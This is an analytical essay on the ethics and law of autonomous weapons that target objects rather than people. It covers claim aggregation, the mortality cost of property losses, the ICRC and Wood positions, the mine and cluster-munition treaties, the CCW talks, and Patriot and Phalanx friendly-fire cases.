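Many philosophers think that no number of damaged laptops could outweigh a grave harm to a person. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain from it and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim, and the right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest total strength of claims that count. So preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving one life, but preventing any number of headaches cannot.

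Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports a survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could, 31% thought that neither could, and 4% thought that both could. The sample is unusual, but it suggests that the majority view appeals to more than the few people who have defended it in print.

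Voorhoeve decides which claims count by asking whether a person could permissibly put her own claim ahead of a stranger's. Someone who can use her resources either to prevent her own paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness may prevent the paraplegia, but she may not put avoiding a headache ahead of curing the stranger.

Voorhoeve's examples concern health, but the test can also be applied to property. Nobody may let a stranger die to save a laptop, so no number of lost laptops can outweigh a death. But a family that would otherwise sleep in the street might be allowed to save its house instead of the stranger, and if so, enough burnt houses could outweigh a life. The view therefore gives some support to treating machines that damage cheap objects more leniently than machines that kill. However, it separates large losses from small ones rather than people from objects, since a person's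 headache also counts for nothing against a life.

Critics object that, under this test, whether a loss counts depends on what else is at stake. Thousands of lost laptops might count against a broken arm, but the same laptops no longer count if someone on the other side would also die. Patrick Tomlin argues that views of this kind violate plausible requirements of consistency, and Mann's *The relevance view* defends them against him. Adding up every loss, however small, avoids the problem, but then enough headaches would outweigh a life.

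### Property losses that cause deaths

Small losses may together cause deaths, even if no number of them is as bad as a death. People who lose income spend less on their health, and some of them die earlier as a result. Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, estimated that in the United States in 2019, each $108.5 million of cost led to one expected death, the midpoint of a range from $83.1 million to $133.8 million.

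Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, had derived an earlier version of the figure from a simple formula:

loss per expected death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each extra dollar spent on health

They valued a statistical life at $9.4 million. They estimated that Americans spend between 10.9% and 17.8% of their income on health care, and that health spending changes by 0.7% when income changes by 1%. Together, these figures imply that people spend between 7.6 and 12.5 cents of each extra dollar on health. At about ten cents, a loss of $94 million reduces health spending by $9.4 million. If people spend on their health until further safety is no longer worth the price to them, that $9.4 million would have prevented one expected death.

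Now suppose that a faulty autonomous system destroys $500 million of commercial equipment in the United States and injures nobody. Dividing $500 million by $108.5 million gives about 4.6 expected deaths. The result varies a great deal with the estimate:

| Basis of the estimate | Loss per expected death | Expected deaths from a $500 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, upper end | $133.8 million | 3.7 |
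| Formula, midpoint | $108.5 million | 4.6 |
| Formula, lower end | $83.1 million | 6.0 |
| Data on income and mortality, highest | $38.5 million | 13 |
| Data on income and mortality, lowest | $9.1 million | 55 |

The last two rows come from seven studies that Yakusheva, van den Broek-Altenburg and colleagues reviewed in *Lives saved and lost* (2022), which weighed the deaths that American COVID-19 measures prevented against those that the economic downturn may have caused. The seven studies compared death rates with income directly instead of using a formula. This method has a serious weakness because illness lowers people's earnings, so some of the link between poverty and death exists because illness causes poverty. The Regulatory Review's *How Much of an Income Drop Will Take a Life?* (2018) adds that recklessness, which is hard to measure, also affects mortality and may be correlated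 with income. Broughel and Viscusi think these studies exaggerate the number of deaths for such reasons.

The number of deaths a financial loss causes also depends on who bears it. In one study that Yakusheva and colleagues reviewed, losses caused one death per $9.1 million if everyone lost the same share of their income, and one per $25.1 million if richer people lost a larger share. A $500 million loss would therefore cause about 55 deaths in the first case and about 20 in the second. So compensation may save lives if it moves a loss from poor owners to richer taxpayers, even though the equipment is still gone.

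The calculation assumes that the $500 million is a real loss. If a trading error merely moved the money from one investor to another, the winner could spend more on health while the loser spent less. The calculation also assumes that the lost health spending was about as effective as the formula implies. Broughel and Viscusi cite a study in which expansions of Medicaid, the American public insurance programme, saved a life for every $327,000 to $867,000 spent. If the owners' losses cut off care that effective, many more than five people would die.

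The size of each person's loss may also matter. If taxpayers reimburse the owners and 50 million people each lose $10, it is hard to believe that anyone will skip a doctor's appointment because of it. The economists Portney and Stavins objected in 1994 that damage to health is likely only when people lose a lot of income, for example by losing their jobs. Broughel and Viscusi reply that even small losses cause deaths when enough people bear them, and cite a study that found little difference between concentrating a cost on one industry and spreading it across society. But that study relied on a model of income and mortality, so it isn't direct evidence that $10 losses cause deaths.

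Evidence from recessions is even less favourable to the calculation. In *Lives versus Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025) compared parts of the United States that the late-2000s recession hit harder with parts it hit less hard. They found that a rise in unemployment as large as that recession's reduced the average yearly death rate by 2.3%, and that the effect lasted at least ten years. They attribute the fall mainly to wider effects of lower economic activity, and cleaner air seems to have been an important one.

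This shows that economic losses don't always increase deaths. Lost income could still have killed people, but fewer than cleaner air saved. A drone that burns down a warehouse destroys wealth without cleaning the air, so the estimate of four or five deaths might still be about right in that case. It would be much less reliable for an attack that closed polluting factories for a year.

If the estimate is right, it creates a difficulty for Voorhoeve's view. Spread over 50 million people, 4.6 expected deaths are an added risk of about 1 in 11 million each. A risk that small looks like too weak a claim to outweigh a stranger's life, however many people share it. But four or five people would probably die, and each of them would lose as much as someone the drone had shot. Voorhoeve considers only choices whose results are certain, so the principle as stated doesn't settle whether to weigh each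 person's small risk or the deaths that would probably follow. Simpson and Müller, who judge the use of military robots partly by the risk that each civilian faces, would have little reason to worry about a risk this small, but someone who counts total deaths would worry, even though no doctor could tell which deaths the lost equipment had caused.

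## Identifying targets by sensor and the weapons rules built on it

The harm a machine does depends on how often it strikes the wrong thing and what that thing is worth. The argument's third premise is that machines make fewer such mistakes with objects than with people, because objects are easier to identify. The premise also matters in law, since several weapons treaties restrict devices triggered by vehicles less than those triggered by people.

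### From sensor to strike

An autonomous weapon's sensors measure heat, weight, sound, shape, speed or radio signals. Software or a simple mechanism compares the readings with the weapon's target profile, and the weapon strikes if the match is close enough.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) emphasises that whoever switches on an autonomous weapon does not choose what triggers it, and probably won't know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

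Some profiles are much narrower than others. A gun that defends a ship may fire only at small objects approaching very fast, and hardly anything except a missile fits that description. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, which can come from civilian radars as well as military ones. A simple anti-vehicle mine explodes under anything heavy enough, including a school bus. All three weapons select objects, but only the gun's profile comes close to covering only lawful targets.

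A target profile can contain only what a sensor can measure, whereas the legal status of an object often depends on how people are using it. Sensor measurements are enough to establish the status of an incoming missile, but a truck full of ammunition may have the same shape and heat as a truck full of flour.

A weapon can therefore go wrong even when its sensors work perfectly. A better sensor might prevent it from mistaking a combine harvester for a tank. But if a truck carried soldiers in the morning and is carrying a family in the afternoon, a weapon that destroys it then has correctly identified the truck its user wanted to hit, and a better sensor would only make it more certain to hit the family.

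### Targets whose legal status can change

The ICRC's legal argument is mainly about cases like that truck. The law of war places its duties on human beings, so a person has to judge whether each attack is lawful. A soldier with a rifle can make that judgement just before firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make it when switching the weapon on, because no human intervenes afterwards. The ICRC holds that the attack also legally begins when the weapon is switched on.

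The user must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make in its area while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC concludes that the weapon may be used only against targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike.

An object is legally a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military objectives by nature. A hotel becomes one by use when troops sleep in it, and loses that status when they leave. A bridge may become one if enemy forces are about to cross it.

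The ICRC's claim that the status of objects such as tanks varies less and depends less on context is hard to dispute, even though a tank's status can change. A tank that its crew abandoned months ago, or that the attacker's own side has captured, may have the same outline as before.

A person's legal status can change within seconds, because the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves. Surrender can be hard to recognise, since governments disagree about what the gestures mean. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may also produce much the same sensor readings as one about to raise it.

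Civilians are even harder to identify as targets, because they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Whether they are doing so can depend on their motive, which no sensor measures. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if he is taking them to help the other side, but he remains protected if he wants to sell them for his own profit.

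The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also warns that armies using swarms of these weapons might leave no survivors if the weapons could not recognise people who were wounded or surrendering. Fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors is a war crime, known as denying quarter.

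Under this argument, hotels, bridges and requisitioned trucks belong with people rather than with missiles and tanks, so it separates people from objects less neatly than the third premise does. Most objects in a war zone are civilian objects that an army might use for a while, and in this respect they are more like people than like tanks.

Instability also matters more the longer the weapon stays active. Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour that the army returns a requisitioned truck to its owner. Ten minutes after activation, the chance that the truck is civilian again is under 2%. After six hours it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The risk grows even though the truck and the sensor stay the same, which is one reason the ICRC wants limits on duration as well as on targets.

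### Counting the look-alikes

The share of an autonomous weapon's strikes that hit the wrong objects depends heavily on what else is in the area. Suppose an army sends a weapon to destroy 20 military trucks in a district with 2,000 civilian trucks. The weapon detects 95% of the military trucks and misidentifies 1% of the civilian ones as military. It strikes 19 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, so slightly more than half of its strikes hit civilian trucks.

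Now suppose the target is a vehicle with a much more distinctive shape, so that the weapon mistakes only 0.01% of civilian trucks for it. The expected number of wrong strikes falls to 0.2, or about one for every five such operations. The army could get the same result with the original trucks and the original sensor by using the weapon on a road with only 20 civilian trucks:

| | Civilian trucks | False positive rate | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
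|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary military trucks, busy district | 2,000 | 1% | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| Distinctive vehicles, busy district | 2,000 | 0.01% | 19 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Ordinary military trucks, quiet road | 20 | 1% | 19 | 0.2 | 1% |

The target is an object in every row, so targeting an object does not make the weapon accurate. The number of wrong strikes is the false positive rate multiplied by the number of civilian trucks within the weapon's reach.

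The figures also show why a manufacturer's test results can mislead. In the busy district, 51% of the trucks the weapon flags are civilian, even though it wrongly flags only one civilian truck in a hundred. The 51% is the relevant figure for deciding whether a human should approve each strike. A person who examined an image before each strike and rejected nine in ten of the wrong ones would save 18 civilian trucks and anyone in them. On the quiet road, the same person would save 0.18 of a truck on average, which might not be worth the delay.

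Real error rates also vary. A sensor that works well at noon may do badly in fog, and the enemy has reason to deceive it with decoys or false signals. If the false positive rate on the quiet road rose from 1% to 20%, the weapon would hit four civilian trucks on average instead of 0.2.

The same arithmetic applies to people, but removing civilians from an area doesn't remove everyone the law protects. Suppose 500 soldiers are holding a stretch of front line that every civilian has left, so a weapon has no civilians to mistake for soldiers. If 40 of the soldiers are incapacitated or trying to surrender, and the weapon recognises nine in ten of these, it will still attack four people whom the law protects. An army can move civilian trucks out of an area, but it can't keep the area clear of wounded soldiers, because the fighting keeps wounding more.

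This is the best support for the third premise, and it doesn't rely on dignity. A tank rarely becomes a protected object during a battle, while soldiers often become protected persons. The contrast is weaker when the tank has a crew, since the crew can also surrender, but the tank itself remains a military objective.

### Wood's defence of autonomous weapons

Nathan Wood disagrees with the ICRC about what the law requires. The principle of distinction obliges combatants to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Wood argues that this principle governs attacks, not weapons. A bomb can't tell a civilian from a combatant, but nobody concludes that all bombing is illegal. The people who drop the bomb must make that distinction, and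 Wood thinks the same is true of people who activate autonomous weapons.

Wood and the ICRC are closer on objects than they may appear. Wood accepts that some anti-tank weapons, which detect particular sounds or ground vibrations, may strike farm or construction machinery. Wood thinks this makes some uses of the weapon unlawful, but not the weapon itself. Whether a commander may use it depends on how many such machines are nearby, how important it is to destroy the tanks, and whether a more discriminating weapon is available. The ICRC would likewise condemn an attack in which civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes.

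Wood regards warships and incoming missiles as easy cases, since no civilian ship looks like a warship. Wood also includes military aircraft, which fly faster than airliners and carry electronic identification. But air defences have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft by mistake.

The main disagreement concerns people. Wood points out that the law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, so an attacker doesn't have to guess at unexpressed intentions. Software can already recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. An attacker's duty to spare the wounded depends on the information reasonably available at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and must spare him if he can no longer fight. A pilot strafing the same trench can't tell who is wounded, and so does not break the law by failing to spare them. Wood thinks the duties of people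 who use an autonomous weapon should depend in the same way on what its sensors can detect.

This seems a fair reading of how the law treats pilots, but it implies that an army could reduce its obligations by buying weapons with worse sensors. Wood's partial answer is that commanders must still choose means of attack that minimise harm to civilians. The ICRC adds that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse a commander from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. But the rule Wood cites protects civilians, so it does less for a wounded soldier.

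Wood also gives an example in which autonomy saves lives. An enemy command centre in a city is full of soldiers, but five to ten civilians usually work there too. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol, so it would probably shoot three to five of the civilians. Wood supposes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate to the military advantage. Both attacks would then be proportionate, but Wood argues that choosing the bomb would be illegal.

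One might object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood replies that the commander has directed both weapons at the same target, the command centre. This description of the drone is strained, because nothing about the building makes the drone fire, and it selects the people inside one at a time. Still, the cleaner is more likely to survive the drone than the bomb, so it would be odd to insist on the bomb for her sake.

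The example shows that an autonomous weapon can be better than a bomb, but not that it is better than a weapon under human control. If an operator could watch through the drone's camera and approve each shot, they would probably notice the mop. The drone would then kill fewer civilians than either of Wood's options, so the duty to minimise harm would favour using it. Jamming might prevent this by cutting the radio link, in which case Wood's comparison still holds.

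Civil wars are a harder case for Wood, because fighters may dress like civilians and civilians may carry guns to protect themselves. Wood proposes treating everyone as a civilian until they do something violent, such as aiming a rifle at friendly troops. A machine could follow this rule, but it would miss many lawful targets, including lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone. In terms of the truck example, its detection rate would be far below 95%, but it would produce fewer false positives.

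Wood is probably right that some autonomous attacks on people could be lawful, so an outright ban needs more support than the claim that machines can't distinguish lawful targets. The ICRC has other reasons, which don't depend on how well the best weapons perform when a careful army uses them. It argues that a specific rule would be clearer because governments disagree about what existing law requires. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that weapons designed to target people may spread to criminals and armed groups. Police forces might also use them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

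### Mines and cluster munitions

Governments have regulated simple autonomous weapons for more than a century, starting with weapons that target objects. In 1907 they agreed on rules for naval contact mines, which explode when any ship touches them, whether it is a warship or a merchant ship. The rules therefore required mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Merchant crews were in danger even though only ships set off the mines, which counts against the view that autonomy directed at objects raises no special problem.

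A 1980 protocol restricted landmines, and an amended version in 1996 added requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most governments decided that these rules were not enough for mines that people set off. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but not mines designed to be set off by vehicles.

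The treaty classifies a mine by what is meant to set it off, regardless of whom it kills. A mine that explodes under a bus may kill thirty people and still be an anti-vehicle mine. The treaty also allows anti-vehicle mines to have devices that set them off when somebody tampers with them, although a person is then the trigger. The rule is easy to apply because it depends on how a mine works, which inspectors can examine, rather than on who will drive over it, which nobody can know in advance.

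The number of civilians who could trigger each kind of mine helps to explain why governments treated the two differently. Any villager who walks across a field, including a child, can trigger an anti-personnel mine, while far fewer people drive heavy vehicles across it. But on a busy road, most of the vehicles heavy enough to trigger an anti-vehicle mine may be civilian. The Mine Ban Treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines even there, though the 1996 protocol's precautions cover that case to some extent.

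The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, relies more on the sensor. It exempts munitions that contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage "a single target object", and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The exemption can cover sensor-fuzed munitions, such as artillery shells that release two submunitions to search for armoured vehicles as they fall. Legal commentators whom the ICRC cites take "object" to mean that the exemption is for weapons against vehicles and equipment, not people.

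So the convention doesn't exempt a weapon just because it targets objects. A shell that released fifty vehicle-seeking submunitions would still be illegal. The limits on their number and how long they stay dangerous reduce the harm a poor target profile can do.

The ICRC also cites bans on blinding lasers and on bullets that explode or expand in the human body. Armies may still use lasers and explosives against equipment. These bans treat people differently from objects mostly because of the suffering such weapons cause, and blinding a soldier with a laser is illegal even if the soldier was correctly identified as a target. The bans therefore support the argument's first premise more than its claim about identification.

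### The American directive

American policy uses the distinction between people and objects to decide which weapons need extra scrutiny. The Pentagon's 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons from special review if they defended crewed bases and vehicles and did not select people as targets. It also exempted autonomous systems that used non-lethal means, such as electronic jamming, against equipment. Most other autonomous weapons needed approval from senior officials before development and again before the armed forces fielded them.

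The 2023 directive, which refers to "materiel targets", kept this structure and extended the defensive exemption to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

Under either version, a weapon that falls outside the exemptions is not illegal, and officials may still approve one that targets people. Selecting an object does not guarantee an exemption, because an autonomous weapon that targets trucks behind enemy lines must go through the same review as one that targets soldiers.

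The exemptions are easier to justify by how few civilian objects resemble the target than by the fact that the target is an object. Few civilian objects near a base resemble incoming rockets, and a supervisor can switch the weapon off. Military trucks behind enemy lines can be confused with many civilian vehicles, and there may be no one supervising the weapon. "Materiel" is also a broader category than the ICRC's military objectives by nature, and it includes aircraft with pilots in them.

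### The negotiations in Geneva

The ICRC wants governments to write two of these distinctions into a treaty. In a 2026 working paper, it proposed banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC also proposed that all other autonomous weapons should attack only targets that are military objectives by nature.

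Besides restricting the targets, the ICRC wants limits on how long such weapons operate, how large an area they cover and how many strikes they make, and it would allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Human supervisors should be able to intervene where feasible. Users must also consider reverberating effects, the indirect harm to civilians that follows from damage to an object. The ICRC's view is therefore a cautious form of the threshold version, in which a machine may strike a tank without approval for each strike, but only under conditions that make mistakes unlikely.

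Governments are negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. An expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible rules. Earlier drafts restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, but the July 2026 draft dropped this limit and contained no ban on targeting people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that both omissions seriously weakened the text, although it still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. It was particularly concerned about objects whose status changes, such as a bus that carries troops and then returns to civilian use.

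The experts also had to decide what made a weapon "lethal". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, describes a 2025 draft in which the word referred to a capacity to cause death. The chair later replaced that explanation with a clause about "loss of life". The expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* provided that a weapon could still count as lethal even if people could also use it merely to damage objects or cause injury.

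In September 2026 the chair said that, under the version then before the group, the test is what a system can do, not its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. An anti-tank weapon therefore counts if it can kill the crew, even if its makers thought only about the tank. A device that catches small drones in a net would probably not count.

The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that a person has identified. If a commander sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain type, the weapon still selects among them and the definition covers it, but it may fall outside the definition if the commander has identified a particular formation. This fits the concern about legal status, because a human who has identified the formation has already examined the actual targets.

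The definition covers many weapons that attack objects, because of what they can do to people, but the ICRC's proposed ban would apply only to weapons that people trigger or that have profiles representing people. A treaty could use the definition to set which weapons it regulates and the ban to set which of those it prohibits.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the legal news service Jurist, the 128 member states instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will then decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted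 the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The convention works by consensus, so a few governments could prevent a stronger result. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections. Türkiye had told the expert group in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It did not want references to human control to imply constant direct control over a weapon, and wanted to protect legitimate research and industry.

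Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Supporters argued that governments had not designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

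That total doesn't measure support for a ban on weapons targeting people, because a government could support a treaty that requires human control over every autonomous weapon without treating human targets as a separate category. Opposition is easier to infer, because a government that rejects any binding prohibition also rejects a binding ban on targeting people. Stop Killer Robots criticised the November outcome for delaying such a ban. If the expert group proposes one, any member state can still block it.

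## Weapons that attack machines and the people they have killed by mistake

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that select and attack machines without a person approving each strike. The record of these weapons shows how often they kill people and how much human supervision has helped prevent this.

### From detection to firing

The Phalanx is a gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. Canning notes that it does jobs that are usually split between separate systems. It searches for targets, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires, checks whether it has destroyed the target and stops. The crew decides when to switch it to automatic and can order it to cease fire, but they have very little time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last five kilometres in about 17 seconds, and one three times as fast takes less than six.

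Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires interceptor missiles from the ground. Its radar detects objects, and its software classifies them by flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answer an electronic identification signal. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot won't fire until an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that the operator can also abort the interceptor in flight. Canning's slides give the example of a missile travelling about a mile a second that the radar picks up 50 miles away. It would arrive in about 50 seconds, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach it.

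The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It searches for radar signals and dives at the source. Its users choose the area and the kinds of radar it attacks, but not the particular radar.

CAPTOR, which the US Navy used from 1979 to 2000, was a sea mine that contained a torpedo. It detected submarines by sound and launched the torpedo at them, but did not attack surface ships. Anti-vehicle mines are much simpler. Most respond to weight, and some to a vehicle's magnetic field.

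| Weapon | What sets it off | Last point at which a person can intervene | Time to do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | A fast object approaching the ship | While the gun is firing | Seconds |
| Patriot in automatic mode | A flight path that fits a threat | While the interceptor is in flight | A minute or less |
| Harpy | A radar signal | Before launch | None after launch |
| CAPTOR | The sound of a submarine | Before laying | None after laying |
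| Anti-vehicle mine | Weight or magnetism | Before laying | None after laying |

The crews who can stop a strike have hardly any time to do it. The vehicle that sets off a mine, however, may have been in plain view for several minutes, long enough for an observer to see that it was a school bus, but nobody is watching. The urgency that justifies letting a Phalanx fire by itself therefore doesn't justify using a mine.

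### Patriot in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. With about a minute to decide, they sent an identification request, got no reply and fired.

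A human decision therefore came before the launch, but it did not prevent the mistake, because the crew had little to go on except the symbol on the screen. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their system lacked one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft were using. The Tornado's identification system also had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew didn't know about. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types found worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have.

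The British inquiry thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. When operators see only what the software has already concluded, their approval hardly makes a false positive less likely, and *q* is almost equal to *p*. (The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but by this it means that the battery was operating without its usual links to headquarters.)

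After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready again. Early in April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

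It is hard to say whether a human ordered that strike. The officer's words caused the launch, but the officer had not decided to shoot at anything. The officer therefore met Taddeo and Blanchard's causation condition for fair blame, but not their intention condition. An Army board still recommended a reprimand because the officer could have aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

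The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. However, two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Two mistakes are a tiny fraction of the about 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew in the same 30 days. The two rates differ so much because, as with the trucks in the busy district, almost everything within range was something the weapon should have left alone.

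These cases count against the idea that military aircraft are easy to identify. Wood thinks they are, partly because they carry electronic identification, but the Defense Science Board found that the encrypted system in use "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that also called the rate of positive identification too low and recommended that crews operate Patriot manually. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature would not have saved the three airmen, because a Tornado is a military aircraft whichever side it is on.

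Manual control can fail too. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. When he began studying the accidents in 2004, an Army general asked him how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of monitoring. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

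Requiring approval from further up can also make a defence too slow. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriot batteries to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so the loss from stopping to ask, *c*, turned out to be zero. The Air Force could not have known that when it gave the order.

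### Human mistakes and broken guns

Some of the worst mistakes in air defence have been human decisions. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had given permission to fire at what the crew believed was an Iranian fighter descending towards the ship. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but under pressure the crew reported that it was descending.

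On 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet. If they are right, a pilot in a cockpit made much the same mistake as was made with the Patriot batteries in 2003.

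The Phalanx has also killed by accident. During an exercise in 1989, the gun on the USS *El Paso* hit a target drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. The gun was still shooting at an object, but some of the rounds struck another American ship, the *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. An officer had given the order to fire too early, and both crew members ejected safely.

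The deadliest accident with an automated gun may not have involved autonomy. In October 2007, during a training exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung round while firing, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen others. The South African military later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure, although early press coverage speculated about a software fault and people often cite it as a case of a robot killing its own side. If the military's account is correct, the gun did not select or misidentify the soldiers, so a better target profile would not have prevented the deaths.

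The people killed in these accidents were either inside an aircraft that a machine or a crew had misidentified or in a gun's line of fire. No sensor mistook a person for a piece of equipment. The third premise is about how easily machines can recognise objects compared with people, but the usual error was to mistake one object for another, and the harm depended on who was inside.

### Debris from successful interceptions

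An interception can also kill people when the defence system works as intended. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles at the Gulf states, most of all at the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites an Emirati interception rate above 90%, based on government figures, and reports that falling debris caused some of the civilian deaths in the Gulf. Most of the people killed or injured were migrant workers.

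Individual incidents give a clearer picture. The newspaper Dawn reported a death from debris in Abu Dhabi at the start of the war, and Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, recorded four later incidents:

| Date in 2026 | Place | What air defences intercepted | Deaths | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Residential area, Abu Dhabi | Missiles | 1 | Dawn |
| 7 March | Al Barsha, Dubai | Missile | 1 | Airwars |
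| 17 March | Baniyas, Abu Dhabi | Ballistic missile | 1 | Airwars |
| 26 March | Sweihan Road, Abu Dhabi | Ballistic missile | 2 | Airwars |
| 1 April | Farm in Fujairah | Drone | 1 | Airwars |

These six deaths are a minimum. The National's *Live updates* (2026) put the UAE's death toll at 11 on 26 March, including two helicopter pilots who died in an accident and a military contractor killed in Bahrain. Debris from interceptions had killed at least five of the other eight. Debris caused most of these deaths mainly because so few missiles got through. Without the interceptions, the missiles would have come down with their warheads intact, and more people would probably have died.

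Requiring a person to approve each launch would have done little for these six people, because the targets really were missiles and drones, and an operator with a minute to decide would have been right to fire. Warnings could do more. On 26 March the Emirati interior ministry sent three phone alerts urging people to take shelter. A commander who has a choice of sites can also place batteries so that wreckage is more likely to fall on empty ground. Both measures depend on decisions that people make before a missile appears.

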